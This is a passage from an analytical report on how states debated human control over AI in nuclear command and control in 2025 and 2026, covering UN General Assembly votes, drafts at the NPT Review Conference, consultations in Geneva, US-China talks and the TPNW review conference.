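France explained on behalf of the three Western nuclear powers why they had rejected the resolution. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), its delegate said the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The delegate then repeated the three countries' 2022 pledge on human control, which is a version of the rule.

Their complaint about benefits has some basis. The preamble mentions opportunities only for disarmament, such as using AI to verify that a state has given up weapons. It does not mention better early warning, which military planners hope for. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, argues that more accurate processing could reduce false alarms and help prevent accidental launches. It also reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, who found that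 American, Chinese and Russian sources all discuss AI for early warning. Some of the Russian sources also describe a use for it in planning retaliation.

Yet none of the operative paragraphs calls on states to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The first expressly covers systems that already contain AI, so a government could accept the demand and still use software to filter out false missile tracks. Australia also wanted more about AI's opportunities but voted in favour. In the separate votes, the three governments opposed even the paragraph that only schedules another discussion, although it has nothing to do with the balance between risks and benefits.

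Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The vote on the agenda fits this explanation, but none of the three governments gave it as a reason.

Russia objected more directly to the process. Its delegate said that separating nuclear AI from the wider question of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any such discussion. The delegate also called the initiative premature because governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

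The point about definitions is the strongest objection raised, and some supporters shared it. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text ignored what is specific about human control over nuclear weapons and did not explain concretely how follow-up work should proceed. It also abstained on the warning about technical flaws, which it thought confused general computer risks with those particular to AI. But the lack of a definition is also a reason to start talks, and the text's third paragraph asks states to develop common understandings. Russia's real disagreement with the sponsors is over who should take part. Nakamitsu's call to use "every available forum" allows for talks among the nuclear powers, but not for limiting discussion of the subject to those powers.

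India's reasons for abstaining resembled parts of both positions. Its delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is human control in the narrow sense. But the delegate also said that the subject needed more deliberation, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, given how firmly its political leaders control the weapons. If ORF is right, the rule would have required little change from India in practice, at least for now.

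Pakistan had different reservations. According to RSIS, it thought the text missed risks outside command systems and overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage those systems and what they disclose. It did not dispute the warning itself. In an earlier submission on military AI, Pakistan wrote that combining AI with nuclear force posture and employment policies could lead to miscalculation and accidents, and it was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the paragraph on technical flaws. RSIS says only that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, which does not explain why China abstained on a text whose preamble cites its own 2024 statement with the United States.

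Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no explanation of vote on the text from Israel or North Korea. North Korea told the committee on 30 October that its nuclear status was irreversible, but it was speaking about other drafts.

The committee's rules bar sponsors from explaining their votes, so Mexico could not formally answer these objections. It had tried to address some of them when it introduced the draft on 30 October, before Russia spoke. Its delegate said that the text created no new mechanism or process, cost nothing, and reflected proposals other governments had made since July. The delegate also argued that doing nothing would increase the risk of catastrophe.

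Egypt regretted that these compromises had stripped the draft of "a considerable portion of its ambitious and robust outlook" and that the nuclear powers still did not support it. The compromises did help win support from other governments. Switzerland attributed its vote in favour to the changes made during the consultations.

Other supporters addressed the worry that requiring human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had voted for the text "not as a license for any use or threat of use". Its delegate also said that nuclear powers must account for their disarmament to the whole international community, which conflicts with Russia's view of who should lead the discussion. Iran added that reducing risk cannot replace disarmament. The sponsors had written the same principle into the preamble and, like Nakamitsu, called for human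 control only until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

### The wider resolution on military AI

The nuclear subject reduced support for resolution 80/23. On the same day in December, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, which was 49 more votes in favour than resolution 80/23 received. Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea opposed both, but France, the United Kingdom, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed the general text nor abstained on it. Resolution 80/58 provides for informal exchanges among states in Geneva in 2026 to discuss the Secretary-General's report and possible next steps.

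The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but this time, Klare reports, its delegation warned that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States was therefore resisting UN discussion of military AI even where nuclear weapons were not the main subject. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose a general UN discussion of military AI, but they did oppose one about their own nuclear command systems.

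## 2026: the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference and the months after it

On 10 February 2026, eleven weeks before the NPT Review Conference opened, Nakamitsu's office and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held an online briefing on AI and the treaty. According to UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), the briefing covered non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy in ninety minutes, which left little time for command and control. The panel included Alice Saltini, who in 2023 had proposed a moratorium on high-risk AI models, and an official from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Nakamitsu was not listed as a speaker.

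### What Nakamitsu expected of the conference

At a press conference in New York on 24 April, three days before the Review Conference opened, Nakamitsu was asked whether delegates would discuss AI and nuclear weapons. She replied that AI in nuclear command was "beginning to be discussed on different platforms" and that states would hold consultations in Geneva later in the year. IPS's *'Significant Stress' as UN Prepares for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) also quotes her as seeing "an increasing awareness" that in nuclear command and control, "obviously humans have to retain oversight".

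Nakamitsu's reference to command and control came closer to human control in the wide sense than her October remarks, which mentioned only the weapons. But she spoke of oversight, which can mean less than control. Specialists distinguish a human in the loop from a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it first. A person who watches an early-warning program and can switch it off has oversight of it. Nakamitsu was answering a question, however, and probably did not intend such a fine distinction.

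The IPS article also paraphrases Nakamitsu as saying that the Review Conference might not be the forum for further discussion of the issue. This seems to be a retreat from October 2025, when she named the NPT review process among the forums states should use, but she may only have meant that talks were under way elsewhere.

She also had good reason to expect little. An outcome document needs consensus, and six months earlier four of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states had voted against resolution 80/23, while China abstained. In a Jiji Press interview published on 23 April, *U.N. Official Calls for Concessions at NPT Review Meeting* (2026), she acknowledged that the parties would struggle to produce a comprehensive document on any subject, but thought they might agree on a narrower one about how they review the treaty.

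A forecast is therefore the better reading, although she did little in public to change the odds. On the opening day, in Nakamitsu (2026), *NPT Review Conference Reception with Performance by the Kronos Quartet*, she mentioned "rapid technological change" but not AI. On 30 April she introduced a UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. In that speech, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), she described nuclear risk as "at its highest level" and again did not mention AI. Neither occasion required her to discuss AI, but she had included the rule on human control at a similar event in October. UNODA lists nine more of her statements between 1 May and 1 June, and none has a title about AI in nuclear command.

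### What the nuclear-weapon states promised

Guterres did raise the subject when he opened the conference on 27 April. According to the United Nations, he warned that AI and quantum computing were adding to the nuclear threat, and repeated that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humanity must never give up control over them. Like Nakamitsu's October wording, this covers control over the weapons themselves, not only the decision to use them.

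Several nuclear-weapon states addressed human control in their national reports to the conference. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States promised to always keep a human "in the loop" when its systems inform or carry out a presidential decision on nuclear use. In 2022 it had limited the promise to actions "critical" to those decisions. Because the new promise omits that word, officials can no longer exempt software by calling it helpful but not critical. But a single human somewhere in the process of informing the president might be enough to keep the promise.

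How the US government reads it will matter, because the US military increasingly relies on AI. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. He did not make clear in the quoted remark whether this included early-warning data. Daryl Kimball quoted the remark in a July speech, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball was concerned that faster analysis could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as the decisions based on them. Oversight of the plans matters because a president who chooses among prepared options depends on the people or systems that prepared them.

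Russia reported that "human involvement and judgment" play a decisive role in its nuclear affairs, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. France referred to the 2022 pledge. China had written in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and keep all relevant weapons systems under their control. India, which is not a party to the treaty, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control.

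All five nuclear-weapon states had thus endorsed some version of the principle. But the Arms Control Association found in July that they had not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

### Human control in the draft outcome document

The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the outcome document on 6 May. In 2022, delegates did not receive a comparable text until the final week, according to Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). Viet's draft called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command and control, and several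 wanted it to require human control specifically over decisions on nuclear use.

Viet partly met these requests in his first revision, on 13 May. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that he added "in particular artificial intelligence" to the passage on the risks of emerging technologies. He also appears to have narrowed the main rule, so that human control covers "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" and no longer the weapons themselves. The evidence for this change is *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial and unverified comparison of the two drafts, whose quotations match those the UN and the Arms Control Association published where they overlap. Delegations had asked for a sentence on use decisions in addition to the general rule, but Viet seems to have replaced the rule with it.

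| Draft | Human control | AI and other new technology |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 6 May | Over nuclear weapons, at all times | Parties to agree measures against the risks of emerging technologies |
| First revision, 13 May | Over decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same, with AI named |
| Final draft, 22 May | No mention | Discussions on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies |

The measures in the first two drafts were meant to address interference with communications and command systems, and the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces, as when both depend on the same satellites. According to the unofficial comparison, both drafts also suggested keeping weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert and giving leaders more time to decide. Those steps would make a machine's false alarm less dangerous, whether or not a state used AI.

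The revised rule required little of the nuclear-weapon states. It was narrower than the pledge France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made in 2022, and close to what Xi had accepted in his 2024 statement with Biden. It also welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' own statements on the subject. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, along with Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea, among those that endorsed some version of the language. South Korea had abstained on the General Assembly's demand in resolution 80/23, so the softer text or the different setting attracted at least one government that had not supported the resolution. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

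Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary. In the last week, Viet moved the negotiations behind closed doors after delegates had spent two sessions on the preamble of his second revision without finishing it. By the final draft, on 22 May, he had removed the rule on human control and the passage about interference with command systems. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that only discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies remained. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, had complained in October that resolution 80/23 neglected AI's benefits.

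Specialists disagree about who was responsible. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. If Rauf is right, the other four may have been willing to accept it, and Sethi and Samudra's evidence reflects a Russian position more than a shared one. The other four could also have stayed silent because Russia was objecting for them. Their opposition to resolution 80/23 makes that plausible, but the delegations' public statements don't settle it.

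Russia's objection was consistent with its opposition to resolution 80/23. Russia was willing to describe its own practice in a national report, but not to accept a common rule that other governments could use to judge that practice.

The elimination half of Nakamitsu's formula also fared poorly. According to Sethi and Samudra, Russia changed "total elimination" to "ultimate and complete elimination", which puts the goal further off. The final draft also referred to the humanitarian consequences of "nuclear war", whereas in 2010 the parties had referred to those of "any use" of nuclear weapons. Mexico accused those behind the change of trying to "trivialise the use of nuclear weapons". Some officials have a similar worry about rules on human control.

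### Why there was no consensus

The conference ended on 22 May without an outcome document, as its predecessors had in 2015 and 2022. Viet did not put the final draft forward because he saw that the parties did not agree on it. He mentioned difficulties in more than one section, but said a very important reason was a sentence in paragraph 15 that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, cite diplomats in the talks who said the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage on the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

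Other disputes made agreement harder. Viet angered several European states, Japan and South Korea by dropping paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, apparently because Russia objected. Many states without nuclear weapons were unhappy that the text did not commit the nuclear powers to resume arms control negotiations.

AI played no visible part in the collapse. Viet had already removed the contested language on human control, and Flatoff and Kimball do not name AI among the causes. The American delegate said that the United States had been ready to join consensus on the final draft, and Russia regretted that Viet had not submitted it for adoption. If Washington and Tehran had settled their dispute, the parties might well have adopted a document that called for discussions on emerging technologies but did not mention human control.

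At the closing press conference, Nakamitsu urged the parties to take three failures in a row "very seriously" and reminded them that their legal obligations remained in force. Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus, raising arms race fears* (2026) quotes her as saying it was "simply wrong" for the nuclear-weapon states to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation obligations if they neglected their own duty to disarm. The NPT parties' next chance to adopt a rule on human control in an outcome document will be the Review Conference due in 2031, for which the first preparatory meeting is due in 2028.

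### Consultations in Geneva and talks in Shenzhen

The consultations Nakamitsu had mentioned in April took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Her office organised them under resolution 80/58, on military AI in general. The April headline of a Russian news agency's report on her press conference, NAMPA's *UN States to Hold Consultations on AI in Nuclear Command, Control Systems* (2026), had suggested a narrower subject. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that most of the discussion concerned conventional warfare. Experts described software that identifies targets, such as the Maven system US forces used in Iran, and software that recommends courses of action to commanders.

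Some participants warned that AI in nuclear command could cause escalation, and many said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Many also worried that faster combat decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, but they agreed on little else.

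The United States did not attend the Geneva meeting, which had no text for governments to accept or reject. It was therefore a weaker forum for the question Nakamitsu had been asked about than the NPT Review Conference, where all five nuclear-weapon states had to respond to a specific text. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments use the following months to consider next steps for the General Assembly's autumn session. Resolution 80/23 had already put AI in nuclear command on that session's agenda.

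The United States and China also discussed AI directly with each other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 May, during the Review Conference. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed "denuclearization" but would not say that either had committed to anything. They met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks recorded this, according to Voice of America's November report. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

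Bessent's version is broader than the statement Biden and Xi issued in 2024, because it applies to all military decisions made with AI. It is also weaker, because a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and because neither government has published an exact wording that it could be held to. The 2024 statement was short, but other states could quote it, and the sponsors of resolution 80/23 did so in their preamble.

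### The TPNW review conference

The parties to the TPNW held their first review conference in New York in the week ending 4 December, under the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo. The treaty's 75 parties attended, along with 26 states that have signed but not ratified it and 46 observers. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

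In their final declaration, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command, control, communication "and early warning systems" could raise the risks of nuclear weapons. Because they named early warning, their concern covers the information leaders receive as well as the launch order. They called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, wording that avoids the ambiguity of "nuclear-weapon States" in resolution 80/23.

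The NPT parties had failed to agree on much weaker language in May. The TPNW parties could agree more easily in December because they have already renounced nuclear weapons, so the declaration did not require any of them to change how they run a warning system or transmit an order. It also called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines "imperative". Like Nakamitsu, the declaration's supporters treat human control as a safeguard until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

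It is unclear whether Nakamitsu spoke at the conference, or whether she was still High Representative when it met. She was in office on 1 June, when UNODA recorded a speech she gave on small arms.
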